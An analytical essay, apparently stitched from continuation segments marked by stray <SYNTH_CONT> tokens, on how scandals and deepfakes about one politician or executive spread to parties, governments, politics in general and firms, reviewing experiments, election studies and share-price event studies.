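If people judge a group by the examples they can think of, one bad example should matter less among many. Bless and colleagues found this in *Reducing context effects by adding context information* when they brought further relevant politicians to participants' minds alongside the untrustworthy one. Politicians in general lost less trust, and the specific politicians gained less. The sample of 125 college students was larger than the 32 in the Barschel study, but still modest.

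An institution with one well-known member is more exposed than an institution with several, and size alone offers little protection. A regulator may employ 2,000 people, but someone who can name only its chief has one example to judge it by.

A category's breadth has two opposing effects on generalisation. People are more likely to count someone as a member of a wide category, such as "politicians", than of a narrow one, but a wide category also contains more people who could come to mind and make the bad example count for less. Which effect is stronger depends on how many members people think of, and a news story about one culprit rarely reminds them of the others.

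### Blaming the person or the rules

People's explanations for the act can also affect whether they generalise. Blaming one person's greed gives them a reason to treat that person as an exception, whereas if they think the organisation's rules encouraged the act, the accusation also applies to colleagues who work under the same rules, including those who have never been in the news.

There is less evidence on this condition, and it is more indirect. Von Sikorski cites the political scientists Kumlin and Esaiasson for the argument that a scandal can raise trust in a system that catches the guilty. This argument holds only if people see the wrongdoer as separate from that system.

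People who believe a fabricated scandal will look for its cause, even though the act never happened. At Pikesville, they could have blamed the principal's character or the school's culture. Clearing the principal did not clear the organisation, because Darien's arrest then raised questions about the county's hiring procedures.

### The same accusation against a director and a junior employee

Suppose an agency inspects restaurants, and a news story accuses one member of staff of passing a filthy kitchen in return for a free holiday. Anna, who owns a café, believes it. She used to rate the agency and every member of it she could think of at 60 out of 100. She now rates the accused at 20.

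In the simplest rule that fits Schwarz and Bless's model, Anna's rating of the agency is the average of her ratings of the members she thinks of and counts as part of it. Schwarz and Bless don't give a formula. If ratings of people and of the agency are equally spread out, the transfer ratio can be calculated from rating points instead of effect sizes.

| Accused | Other members Anna thinks of | How Anna sees the accused | Agency's new rating | Transfer ratio |
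| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director | One | Part of the agency | (20 + 60) ÷ 2 = 40 | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 |
| Director | Three | Part of the agency | (20 + 180) ÷ 4 = 50 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |
| Junior inspector | Three | Part of the agency | (20 + 180) ÷ 4 = 50 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |
| Junior inspector | Three | An exception | 180 ÷ 3 = 60 | 0 ÷ 40 = 0 |
| Junior inspector | Three, now rated 50 each | A product of bad rules | (20 + 150) ÷ 4 = 42.5 | 17.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.44 |

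A scandal about the director harms the agency as much as one about the inspector if Anna thinks of the same number of colleagues in each case and sees both of the accused as part of the agency. Under this rule, rank matters only if it changes who comes to mind or how Anna sees the accused.

It probably changes both. The director may be the only person at the agency whom Anna can name, which makes the first row likely. The director is also responsible for the rules, so Anna can hardly blame the director and excuse the rules. She can more easily dismiss an unknown inspector as an exception.

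Typicality has the opposite effect. Anna has met inspectors but never the director. If her café's last inspection seemed unfair, she may decide that they are all like this, and the inspector's case could then damage the agency nearly as much as the director's. None of the experiments described here varied the rank of the accused, so they don't show how often this happens.

Treating the director as an exception could still hurt the agency. Suppose Anna had rated the director, whom she admired, at 80 and three colleagues at 60 each. The agency's average rating would have been 65 with the director and 60 without. The agency would have lost the benefit of the director's good reputation, much as the Christian Democrats lost the benefit of Weizsäcker's.

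## From a politician to the party

Harm from a scandal about one person probably spreads more easily to a party than to any other institution, because voters encounter the politician and the party together, often on the same ballot paper. One experiment found that a deepfake of a politician caused no significant loss for the party, while one study of election results found that a real scandal lost the party many votes. The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large loss, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

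### The crucifixion joke

In October 2019, Tom Dobber and four colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed 278 Dutch adults a video of a leading politician from the Christian Democrats (CDA), a large centre-right party. The video introduced him for eight seconds, then showed five seconds of a television interview. Half the participants saw the genuine interview, and half saw a deepfake in which he joked, "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it". The joke puns on an ordinary Dutch idiom for "don't pin me down on it". The researchers chose the joke because he was a prominent Christian in a party with a largely Christian base.

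The fake was crude, and the researchers compared its mouth movements to those of a ventriloquist's dummy. But only 12 of the 84 people who doubted the clip wrote that someone had probably manipulated it. Participants then rated the politician on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence, and his party with a single question.

| What people rated | Original clip | Deepfake | Loss | Standard deviation | Effect size of the loss |
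| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The politician (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.31 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| His party (0 to 10) | 4.76 | 4.46 | 0.30 | 2.32 | 0.13 |

The averages come from *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*, and the last two columns are calculated from its published figures. Only the politician's loss was statistically significant. The transfer ratio is 0.13 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.4, so the party seems to have lost a bit less than half as much as the politician.

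That ratio is close to useless on its own. The 95% interval for the change in the party's rating runs from a loss of about 0.85 points to a gain of about 0.25. Even if the politician's loss were exactly 0.30, the true ratio could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.2, so the party might have gained from the fake, lost nothing, or lost more than the politician did.

Dobber and colleagues planned the experiment to detect an effect size of 0.3, which was the size of the politician's loss. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a loss of 0.13 takes about five times as many people. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed about 930 people in each group, but they had 144 and 133. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the harm spread to the party, and citing it as evidence that deepfakes leave parties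 unharmed is a misreading.

The researchers averaged nine questions about the politician but asked only one about the party, which also pushes the ratio down. Averaging smooths out careless answers, which otherwise widen the spread of scores and make the same loss look smaller as an effect size. With nine questions about the party, the ratio might have been higher.

### An accident in how the groups fell

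The researchers also split participants by whether they had voted for the CDA in the past five years. The effect sizes are again calculated from the published figures.

| Participants | Politician's loss | Effect size | Party's loss | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDA voters (36 saw the deepfake, 24 the original) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Everyone else (107 and 109) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

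The party lost more in each of these groups than in the sample as a whole because chance put more CDA voters in the deepfake group (25%) than in the comparison group (18%). CDA voters rate their party higher, which hid part of the damage. If the deepfake and comparison groups had contained equal shares of CDA voters, the party's loss would have been about 0.48 points instead of 0.30, with an interval from a loss of 0.98 to a gain of 0.03. The transfer ratio would have risen to about 0.6.

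This makes some spillover more likely than the headline result suggests, but doesn't prove it. Nobody planned this correction in advance, and people who look for corrections after seeing the results tend to find ones that produce an effect.

Dobber and colleagues concluded that loyalty protected CDA voters from the deepfake, because the losses were significant only among other people. But there were only 60 CDA voters, so almost any loss among them would have failed to reach significance. The effect size for the party was the same in both groups, which is no sign of protection. CDA voters did seem more forgiving of the politician, but with so few of them, the gap between 0.06 and 0.42 could easily be chance.

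### Fourteen devout voters

The experiment's best-known finding about parties concerns microtargeting, or sending people messages tailored to what a campaign knows about them. The politician's rating fell significantly among people who weren't religious and barely moved among Christians, where the researchers had expected the joke to do more harm.

They then looked at a narrower group, Christians who prayed at least once a week and had voted for the CDA. Fourteen of them had seen the deepfake and ten had seen the original. The party's rating was 6.07 after the deepfake and 7.30 after the original, a difference of 1.23 points and an effect size of nearly 1. The politician's rating was 0.71 points lower after the deepfake, so the fake appeared to hurt the party more than the politician.

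This is weak evidence. The interval for the party's loss runs from about 0.1 to 2.3 points, and the politician's loss is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that the fake could not have helped him. The published averages also imply that CDA voters who prayed less rated both the politician and the party slightly higher after the deepfake (for the party, about 6.4 against 6.2). The joke may have shocked devout voters and amused the rest, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the averages come from groups of only 10 or 20 people.

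Another result from the same data makes the second explanation more plausible. Non-religious participants who saw the deepfake rated Forum voor Democratie, a populist party that the clip never mentioned, at 4.27 out of 10, against 3.03 among those who saw the original. Participants rated eight parties and the researchers compared several subgroups, so some surprising differences were bound to appear by chance. This one might also be a contrast effect, in which an outsider party looks better beside an embarrassed mainstream one.

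Later deepfake researchers seem not to have repeated the measurement. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a larger set of surveys, asked about 1,500 Democrats, 1,500 Republicans and 1,500 independents how favourably they saw the two American parties. But it tested whether a party's *own* deceptive use of AI harms its standing, and a party that deceives people has done something wrong, unlike a party whose politician appears in a fake.

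### The mask affair

The best evidence of electoral damage to a party comes from a real scandal. In early 2021, several members of the German parliament were suspected of profiting from the government's purchases of face masks during the pandemic. They belonged to the governing conservative alliance of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. According to Eckner's *The mask scandal threatening to destroy Merkel's legacy*, one allegedly received about £200,000 in payments, and another allegedly made £500,000 through a consultancy firm. Both denied the allegations.

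Two states, Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate, held elections in March, shortly after the scandal broke. Many people had voted by post before the news came out, and the rest voted at polling stations afterward. Leininger and Rudolph (2025), in *Can individual MPs damage their party's brand?*, used this coincidence to estimate how much the scandal damaged the party.

Party shares differ between postal and in-person voters even when there is no scandal, as Electoral Politics' *Postal Voting in German Elections* illustrates for Germany's main parties. Leininger and Rudolph therefore compared trends in the two kinds of vote instead of comparing the shares directly, a method called difference-in-differences. The example below uses invented numbers to show how it works.

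| The party's share of the vote (invented) | Previous election | Election after the scandal | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postal votes, cast before the scandal | 32% | 29% | −3 points |
| Polling-station votes, cast after it | 30% | 23% | −7 points |

In this example, the party was losing support anyway, and the postal votes show by how much. Its share of polling-station votes fell 4 points more than its share of postal votes, and the method attributes that difference to the scandal.

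The actual estimate was also a loss of about 4 percentage points. The party won roughly a quarter of the vote in each state, so it lost about one supporter in seven. Voters punished the party in both states even though these were state elections, the accused sat in the national parliament, and one of the states had no accused MP. They did so even though the scandal had already caused three conservative MPs to step down, as DW's *Merkel's CDU takes a hit in regional elections* reported.

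The estimate rests on the assumption that, without the scandal, postal and polling-station votes would have moved in step. Many things that hurt the party that spring don't violate this assumption. For example, DW also reported anger about the slow vaccination campaign, which had reached only 7.5% of the population, but postal voters knew about that too, so it should have lowered both kinds of vote. The anger would bias the estimate only if it had grown sharply in the last days before the election.

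The pandemic is a more serious problem. It persuaded many Germans who used to vote in person to vote by post. If those people were unusually loyal to the CDU, polling stations would have lost conservative voters even without the scandal, and the estimate would wrongly include that loss as damage. But some postal voters probably filled in their ballots after the first reports, which would make the estimate too small. The 4-point estimate could therefore be too large or too small, though it is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of polls.

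Leininger (2025) also reports that incumbents and high-profile party members lost more votes than lower-ranking ones. The accused MPs weren't standing in the state elections, so the candidates who lost votes had presumably not been accused. In the Barschel experiment, by contrast, well-known politicians outside the affair seemed to gain. One difference is that students in that experiment judged politicians as individuals, whereas voters also had to decide whether to support the party. Voters may see prominent candidates, but not obscure ones, as representing the party.

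There is no transfer ratio for the mask affair, because the study did not measure how far opinion of the accused MPs fell. The MPs were not on the ballot, so voters could punish only their party. When the accused person is standing, some voters may punish that person instead. Bavaria's state elections let researchers distinguish punishment of the person from punishment of the party, because voters can choose a particular candidate from a party's list. Switching to another candidate on the same list punishes the person, while switching to another party's list punishes the party as well. Rudolph used this feature in *The Role of Public Scandals in the Election Decision* to study members of the Bavarian parliament who misused public money.

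### Why one scandal costs a party and another does not

The deepfake of the CDA politician and the German mask affair differ in almost every relevant way. The deepfake showed one man making a tasteless joke for five seconds. Viewers answered questions immediately afterward and then learned that it was false. The mask affair involved several MPs, public money and an emergency that affected everyone, and it ran in the national news.

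Corruption seems to be an important part of the difference. *Political Scandals Do Not Scare Party Supporters Away* (2019) examined three high-profile scandals in Britain and Germany that involved party leaders but not corruption. It used an interrupted time series, which tracks a party's support over a long period and checks whether it shifts when the scandal breaks, and found no shift. Polls are noisy, so the study cannot rule out a loss of a point or so, but a loss as large as the one in the mask affair would be hard to miss.

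The amount of news coverage also matters. Von Sikorski's review describes research on Spanish corruption cases by Costas-Pérez and two colleagues, who found no loss of votes when coverage was light or when the case went no further in the courts. When prosecutors brought charges and the media reported them heavily, the loss was up to 14%. A fabricated scandal can attract heavy coverage, but it is less likely to lead to charges against the person it shows because the wrongdoing never happened. If the Spanish pattern holds elsewhere, that should limit the damage to the party, at least for fakes that accuse someone of a crime.

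The number of people accused may matter too, but of the 78 studies von Sikorski reviewed, 37 concerned a single politician and only one concerned several politicians from the same party. The averaging rule from the restaurant-inspection example gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a voter rates every politician in a party at 60 and thinks of four of them. If a scandal lowers one to 20, the party's rating falls to 50. If the voter thinks of six politicians and the scandal lowers three of them to 20, it falls to 40. When more politicians are accused, it is also harder to believe that each one is an exception.

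A fake clip of one politician creates a scandal with a single culprit, which is probably the easier kind for a party to survive. Fakes about several members would look more like the mask affair, though no experiment has tested this.

*The impact of political scandals on political support* (Maier, 2010) reports an experiment that used real news coverage to test the old argument that a scandal can raise trust in the system that exposes it. The results did not support that argument. Participants who saw coverage of a scandal became significantly less supportive of politicians and political parties, but their trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy did not change. Parties also lost support in the mask affair. However, Maier's result concerns support for parties in general, so it does not establish how much the culprit's own party loses compared with its rivals.

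### When supporters shield the party

Parties usually count on their own supporters to forgive them. Supporters tend to look for ways to discount unwelcome news, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Von Sikorski's review cites Danish research in which voters reacted less negatively than others to a scandal involving their own party's politician. In the British expenses scandal, people thought MPs from their own party were less involved than other MPs.

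But in other cases, scandals have hurt politicians most among their own supporters. Von Sikorski and colleagues found this with a scandal in Austria's 2017 election campaign, and the fakes of Pelosi and Buma had the same effect.

Supporters think more highly of their party, so their opinion of it can fall further. CDA voters who saw the original clip rated the party at 6.63, while other people rated it at 4.35. This difference explains why supporters can react more strongly, but not why they sometimes do.

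Whether the damage spreads to the party may depend on what the person appears to have done. Loyal voters can easily excuse a failing they don't much mind, but an attack on something they care about gives them a reason to be angry. Dobber and colleagues suggest this explanation for the devout CDA voters, borrowing the idea of a tipping point beyond which partisans stop explaining away bad news about their side. The idea is sensible, but 24 people are too few to test it. The Pelosi fake fits it better, because sympathy with the Capitol rioters would outrage Democrats far more than Republicans.

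Supporters can also protect the party without protecting the politician. A loyal voter may refuse to believe the accusation, which protects both, or may believe it but treat the politician as an exception, which protects only the party. Bless and Schwarz predicted the second reaction among strong partisans, and parties encourage it. Leininger and Rudolph note that parties are quick to present a scandal as one individual's wrongdoing, though the 4-point loss suggests that this did not work well in the mask affair. Removing the politician may make that explanation easier to accept. In the survey experiments in *Scandal, Hypocrisy, and Resignation* (2020), Republicans felt more positive about their party after reading that a hypocritical Republican politician had resigned than after reading about the hypocrisy alone.

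When the accusation rests on a deepfake, supporters who refuse to believe it are right, even if they refuse only out of loyalty. Their disbelief should help the party while the fake is circulating. It helps less if the party's leaders, who know no more than anyone else in the first hours, have already accepted that the clip is real.

Whether a party loses a disappointed supporter's vote depends on the alternatives. In a two-party system, leaving one's party usually means helping the opponent or staying at home. Dutch voters have more choice, and Dobber and colleagues point out that the Netherlands has two other, more orthodox Christian parties. German conservatives also had other parties to choose from. The same drop in rating could therefore lose a party many more votes in the Netherlands or Germany than in the United States. This is one more reason not to translate results from rating experiments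 directly into votes.

### A fake of a party leader before an election

A faked recording of a party's leader comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, because the leader and the party are hard to separate. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real, but it went viral, according to *Beyond the deepfake hype*. The supposed fraud would have benefited the whole party, so voters who believed the clip had little reason to blame Šimečka alone.

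His party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer-SD by 18% to 23%, and many people abroad concluded that the fake had swung the result. According to a press report republished by the AI Incident Database, Smer-SD had been several points behind in the exit polls. The difference between those polls and the result is poor evidence that the fake changed votes, because exit polls question people who have just voted and should have picked up any such change. It more likely reflects errors in the polls or voters who would not admit whom they had chosen.

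Tomáš Valášek, Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, also doubted that the fake had worked. He said the party's own analysis suggested it had done better than its rival at winning over undecided voters in the last days. He had no obvious motive to play down the damage, since it would have been easier to tell supporters that the election was stolen. Still, nobody can know how many more undecided voters the party would have won without the clip. Slovakia had no equivalent of the German postal votes to show, for comparison, how a large group of people had voted just before the recording came out.

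## From politicians to government and politics in general

The evidence of spillover is weaker beyond the party, for the government a politician serves in and for politics as a whole. A scandal usually reduces trust in the accused politician's own government somewhat, and occasionally increases trust in a rival government. Whether politicians in general lose trust depends a good deal on how researchers ask. The studies covered real scandals and invented ones described in text, and none used a deepfake.

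### Partygate and the campervan

Scotland has its own parliament and government, which share power with the UK institutions in London. In 2022 and 2023, the Conservatives, who oppose Scottish independence, governed the UK, and the Scottish National Party (SNP), which supports it, governed Scotland. *Political scandals and vertical contagion in multilevel systems* reports two survey experiments in Scotland, each using a scandal from one of these governments.

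The first concerned Partygate, the allegation that Prime Minister Boris Johnson and his staff held social gatherings that broke COVID-19 rules. In March 2022 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,250 people. One of two randomly assigned groups first read a short reminder of the scandal. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted various groups to behave ethically in their jobs.

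The reminder lowered trust in UK ministers, UK civil servants and MPs, though the drop for MPs was significant only at a looser threshold. It raised trust in Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament by about as much. This is a clear contrast effect, in which the Scottish politicians gained trust without doing anything to earn it.

The second experiment, with 1,053 people in May 2023, used a scandal over the SNP's finances. Police had arrested, questioned and released senior party officials and seized a campervan, so the press called it Campervangate. Reminding participants of the scandal had little effect. Trust in Scottish civil servants fell, and trust in Scottish ministers fell only by the looser test. Ratings of UK politicians did not rise and, if anything, slipped slightly.

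The researchers think the difference comes from how people already saw the two governments. Scots' opinions of London politics were long settled and mostly poor, and a Scottish scandal could not improve them. Their opinions of the Scottish institutions were more favourable, and probably less fixed because the institutions were less than 25 years old. Some people seem to have concluded after Partygate that others could do better, and after Campervangate that perhaps all politicians were equally bad.

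This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the reminders also differed in whom they accused. The Partygate text accused the prime minister and his staff, who worked in the government that people then rated. The SNP text accused party officials of mishandling donations, and none of them was a minister or civil servant. People may have had less reason to connect the affair with the Scottish government.

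The researchers found little clear evidence that views on independence drove the gain for Scottish politicians, so it does not look like point-scoring by nationalists. Opponents of independence lowered their trust in every UK group, while supporters' trust fell significantly only for civil servants. As with the fakes of Pelosi, the people with the most goodwill towards the accused side had the most trust to lose.

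These experiments are limited because they reminded people of scandals that most already knew about. In polls at the time, 77% of Scots said they were following Partygate closely, and only 7% had not heard of the SNP affair. Both random groups had therefore already changed their opinions, and the experiments measured only the added effect of a reminder. The total damage could be much larger, or the reminder's effect could fade within the hour. The experiments also cannot show the effect of hearing about a scandal for the first time, which is how people would encounter a fabricated one.

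The experiments could also have missed small effects. If the groups in the second experiment were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.17, and many spillovers are probably smaller than that.

The researchers don't expect contrast effects everywhere. Partygate was a favourable case because the two governments were rivals run by different parties. They think a loss at both levels is more likely where one party runs both governments.

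### Scandals in Belgian towns

Evidence from Belgium tests the other direction, from local politics up to national government. Before the local elections of October 2018, the press had exposed a series of scandals, such as Publifin, in which politicians collected excessive fees for company meetings they had not attended. *A scandal effect?* (Close, Dodeigne and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 3,978 voters leaving polling stations in 45 municipalities. Press archives showed that scandals had hit nine of these. The table gives the difference in trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, between voters in those nine municipalities and voters elsewhere.

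| Trust in | Simple difference | Allowing for voters' background, type of place and opinion of local politicians | Also allowing for protest voting and satisfaction with local democracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mayor | −1.11 | −0.82 | −0.52 |
| The municipal government | −1.03 | −0.57 | −0.23 |
| The regional government | −0.31 | +0.18 (not significant) | +0.35 |
| The federal government | −0.64 | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.30 |

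Trust was lower mainly in local institutions, and the mayor lost more trust than the municipal government. These figures cannot be used to calculate a transfer ratio, because the mayor was not always the person accused.

Close and colleagues interpret the plus signs as a contrast effect, in which higher governments become a "safe haven" for disappointed voters. This is doubtful, because the gains became significant only after the researchers controlled for satisfaction with local democracy, which a scandal can reduce. Suppose a scandal makes a usually contented voter dissatisfied. The analysis compares her with an equally dissatisfied voter in a town without a scandal, who may be less contented by temperament and trust every government less. The regional and federal governments then seem to gain from the scandal, even if nobody's opinion of them has changed.

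The local loss is better supported. Researchers had run a similar survey in 34 of the municipalities in 2012, and eight of those 34 had a scandal between the two surveys. Trust in the mayor fell in those eight and held steady in the others. Trust in the federal government fell in both groups, which suggests that the local scandals did not cause that decline. Still, nine places is a small sample, and three of them (Liège, Herstal and Saint-Nicolas) are parts of the same urban area.

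### One representative and trust in politicians as a class

*Politicians, Scandals, and Trust in Government* (Bowler and Karp, 2004) is a standard reference for spillover to politics in general. It covers the US House of Representatives bank overdraft scandal and the "sleaze" scandals around British Conservative MPs in the 1990s. People who thought their own representative was involved had lower trust in institutions and the political process. Bowler and Karp concluded that scandals can damage both.

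Distrust of politicians may come before belief in a particular scandal. Someone who thinks all politicians are crooks will readily assume that the local one is too. Kelly and Tilley found this pattern in a survey that questioned the same British voters repeatedly between 2005 and 2010. Those who believed their MP had taken part in the 2009 expenses scandal had already been less satisfied with democracy for years than those who did not. Satisfaction hardly changed in either group between 2008 and 2009.

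For their main test, Kelly and Tilley measured involvement from press coverage and the MPs' actual claims instead of voters' impressions. They had 16,429 respondents in 608 of the 646 constituencies. When press coverage of an MP's claims rose by one standard deviation, approval of that MP fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust in politicians and in Parliament did not fall.

However, the null result is consistent with a loss of general trust of up to 0.007 on the same scale, about a third of the MP's own loss. The MPs lost so little trust that even a transfer ratio of 0.25 would have been hard to detect. The method also compares constituencies with one another, so it cannot detect a loss that the national scandal caused everywhere at once. The share of people who trusted British governments "most of the time" fell by 13 points between 2007 and 2009, although trust had been declining for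 decades.

### Supporters who blamed other politicians

In the Austrian study by von Sikorski and colleagues, a candidate's best-informed supporters lost trust in other politicians. The researchers avoided one weakness of the British evidence by questioning the same 559 people before and after a scandal in the 2017 election campaign.

The scandal was probably the Silberstein affair, which broke about two weeks before the vote. A team working for Tal Silberstein, who had advised the Social Democrats, had secretly run Facebook pages that smeared their conservative rival, Sebastian Kurz. If so, the result is easier to understand, because well-informed supporters could blame an adviser for the pages and still conclude that politics was dirty. It would also mean that the loss was caused by a real scandal about fabricated material rather than a fabricated one.

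The finding is fragile because it rests on informed supporters of one candidate, a small part of the 559-person sample. Kelly and Tilley also point out that the Austrian researchers relied on people's own reports of how much scandal news they had seen. People who seek out such news differ from those who don't. Kelly and Tilley looked for spillover among the most knowledgeable voters in their much larger sample and found none.

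In a Brazilian study, *Consequences of Corruption for Political System Support*, De Micheli and Taylor (2025) compared people questioned before and after news of a corruption scandal. Trust fell even in institutions that the scandal did not involve, and so did support for democracy, which suggests that spillover can be wide. This design captures the immediate effect of the news, which the Scottish reminders missed, but it cannot show how long the loss lasted.

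### Whether people can condemn the culprit

Much of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires. In *Seen One, Seen ‘Em All?* (2019), Halmburger, Baumert and Rothmund ran four experiments in which 950 people in Germany read an invented newspaper report about a politician. In one version he was accused of a crime, either fraud over private flights or possessing and sharing child sexual abuse images. In the other he did something lawful, such as organising a school renovation.

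The first experiment measured harm only to the accused, who lost standing on integrity, goodwill and competence. The other three show how far the harm spread beyond the accused. The table gives each loss as an effect size, with the accused's overall loss calculated from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Accused | Loss for the accused | Loss for the wider group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
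| 268 students | State legislator (fraud) | Not asked | Politicians in general 0.74, political system 0.52 |
| 139 adults of varied ages | National legislator (fraud) | 1.56 | Politicians in general 0.25 |
| 122 students | City councillor (abuse images) | 1.95 | Political system 0.23 |

Spillover was large and significant only when participants were not asked about the accused. In the other two experiments, the transfer ratios were about 0.16 and 0.12, and the wider losses were not statistically significant. For politicians in general, the data are consistent with anything from a tiny gain to a loss about a third as large as the accused's own.

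Halmburger and colleagues suggest that readers want to condemn what they have read about, and that they condemn politicians instead if the questionnaire doesn't mention the culprit. The same may have happened in the Barschel experiment, where the students never rated the culprits either. Opinion polls often ask only about politicians in general, so polls taken during a scandal may exaggerate spillover.

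The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. In every experiment, participants first judged whether the politician's behaviour was acceptable, so the 268 students had already had a chance to condemn it. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants' age, the accused politician's office and the lawful story used for comparison. A direct test would ask a random half of the same people about the culprit, which none of these experiments did.

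Halmburger and colleagues also looked for a hidden spillover in the experiment with 139 adults. People who thought less of the accused tended to think less of politicians in general, and this link implied that the accusation should have lowered the general rating by 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The actual drop was 0.28. The researchers suggest that a contrast effect of 0.52 points made up the difference, because other politicians looked better beside a fraudster. But cynical people rate everybody low, which would create much of this link even if distrust of the accused did not spread to other politicians. The 0.80 is therefore probably too high, and so is the contrast effect calculated from it.

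### What reviews of the research can establish

Spillover was not one of the main outcomes in von Sikorski's review of 78 studies, but researchers often cite the review as proof that scandals spread. For example, *Political scandals and vertical contagion in multilevel systems* cites it for "plentiful evidence" of contagion.

Von Sikorski called his review a meta-analysis, but he did not combine the studies' effect sizes into one estimate, as meta-analyses usually do, because most of the studies did not report enough to calculate them. The studies covered more than 54,000 participants, but 88% of the studies took place in North America or Europe, and only ten followed the same people over time. None of the studies examined the effects of visual scandal coverage, which is a serious gap for applying the results to deepfakes.

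The review also included only articles in English-language academic journals. Journals tend to prefer significant results, and researchers may not write up experiments that found no effect. This publication bias can make a small effect look large.

Suppose the true spillover from a scandal is an effect size of 0.1, and many teams test it with 100 people in each group. Only about one team in ten will find a significant loss. In an experiment of this size, a loss has to be at least 0.28 to be significant, and the teams that find one will report an average loss of about 0.35. If journals publish only those teams' results, readers will think spillover is more than three times as large as it is.

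Praino and Stockemer, in *The Electoral Consequences of Scandals*, reviewed studies of election results and wrote that they "trust" their field does not suffer from publication bias. The blog post *Political scandals and meta-analyses* replies that trust is no reason to rule it out. It also criticises them for counting how many studies found a significant effect, which cannot show how large the effect is. These criticisms concern research on votes, not on trust in government, and the post does not show that any study went unpublished. But publication bias could also affect von Sikorski's review, which searched only published work.

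Among the studies of trust in politicians as a class, the effect size was about 1.05 for the 32 students in the Barschel experiment and 0.74 for 268 German students, while the study of 16,429 British voters found no detectable effect. Publication bias would create this pattern of larger effects in smaller samples, although journals do print some null results, including those of Kelly and Tilley and two of the German experiments. A real difference between reading about a scandal in an experiment and living through one would also create it. These studies cannot separate the two explanations.

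## From an executive or endorser to the firm

A listed company, unlike a party or government department, has a share price that can change within minutes of bad news. Researchers can use it to estimate how much money a firm loses through a scandal about one of its executives or a celebrity who advertises its products. Most of the evidence concerns real scandals. Some covers false stories about firms, and very little covers deepfakes that discredit an executive.

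### How an event study works

On 8 November 2026, the board of Nvidia, whose chips power many AI data centres, announced an inquiry into reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Huang had admitted being unfaithful to his wife. The New York Times had reported that US officials believed a businesswoman close to him was passing information to Beijing, which China denied. The next day Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 9% before closing more than 4% down, according to *Nvidia shares fall 4pc as board investigates CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

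The scandal did not necessarily cause a 4% loss, because Nvidia's price was already swinging for reasons unrelated to Huang. Rahman (2026) reported in *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* that AI shares had slumped the previous Thursday, because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, and had partly recovered on Friday.

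An event study tries to remove such movements. Researchers measure how the firm's shares usually moved with the market before the news, and use this to predict how much they would move after it. The abnormal return is the actual movement minus the predicted one. The table uses invented figures for a firm whose shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% that the market moves.

| Day | Market | Expected change in the firm's shares | Actual change | Abnormal return |
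| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scandal breaks | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.0% | −2.8% |
| The next day | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% |
| Both days together | −0.5% | −0.6% | −4.2% | −3.6% |

If the firm was worth $10 billion before the scandal, the abnormal loss comes to $360 million.

One firm's result is hard to trust, because share prices also move for many small reasons. Suppose this firm's abnormal return typically differs from zero by 1.5% on an ordinary day. Over two days, chance movements would typically add up to about 2.1%, so the 3.6% loss could be partly or even wholly due to chance. When researchers average 100 scandals, the typical chance movement shrinks to about 0.2%, which makes an average loss of half a per cent much easier to detect.

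### Accusations about executives' private lives

Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018), in *The consequences of managerial indiscretions*, pooled 219 such accusations, which concerned sexual behaviour, substance abuse, violence or dishonesty (such as a false degree on a CV). They left out fraud and other wrongdoing at work, since a firm accused of fraud loses value partly because of the fraud itself.

When an accusation became public, the firm immediately lost an average of 1.6% of its market value, or $110 million. If the accusation concerned the chief executive, the average loss was 4.1%, or $226 million, according to Walkling's summary, also called *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions*.

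Rank therefore seems to matter a lot, but the experiments on how people generalise did not test its effect. In an earlier draft, *The Agency Costs of Managerial Indiscretions* (2013), 34% of the accused were chief executives. If the share was similar in the published sample, the average loss after accusations against others was only about 0.3%. The draft's average losses, 1.8% overall and 3.8% for chief executives, imply a loss of about 0.8% for others.

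The percentages barely changed between the two versions, but the dollar amounts fell by about a third, from $176 million overall and $320 million for chief executives. A few very large firms can dominate an average in dollars, so the percentages are the better guide.

The harm went beyond the share price. Mississippi State University's *CEOs Behaving Badly* found that firms with an accused chief executive were 2.1% less likely to win a major new customer in the following year and 5.1% less likely to start a joint venture. Their profit margins fell, and they were more likely than other firms to face shareholder lawsuits and government fraud charges over unrelated matters. A separate study of 139 cases found that auditors spent more time on the accounts of firms with accused leaders and charged them higher fees, so auditors also treated the accusation as information about the firm.

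Cline and colleagues noted in the draft that most of the accusations remained unproven, even when the parties settled for money. Investors marked the firms down anyway, and they would presumably react the same way to a convincing fake in the first hours. The following months would probably differ. The firms in the study were also more likely to manipulate their earnings, so part of their later trouble was genuine. An invented accusation is not evidence of how a firm keeps its books, so there is no reason to expect those lawsuits after a fake. Customers could still leave if they go on believing the story.

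The researchers also considered whether boards leak embarrassing stories about executives they already want to remove. In that case, poor performance would cause the scandal instead of the other way round. They found no sign of this.

### Industries that investors already distrust

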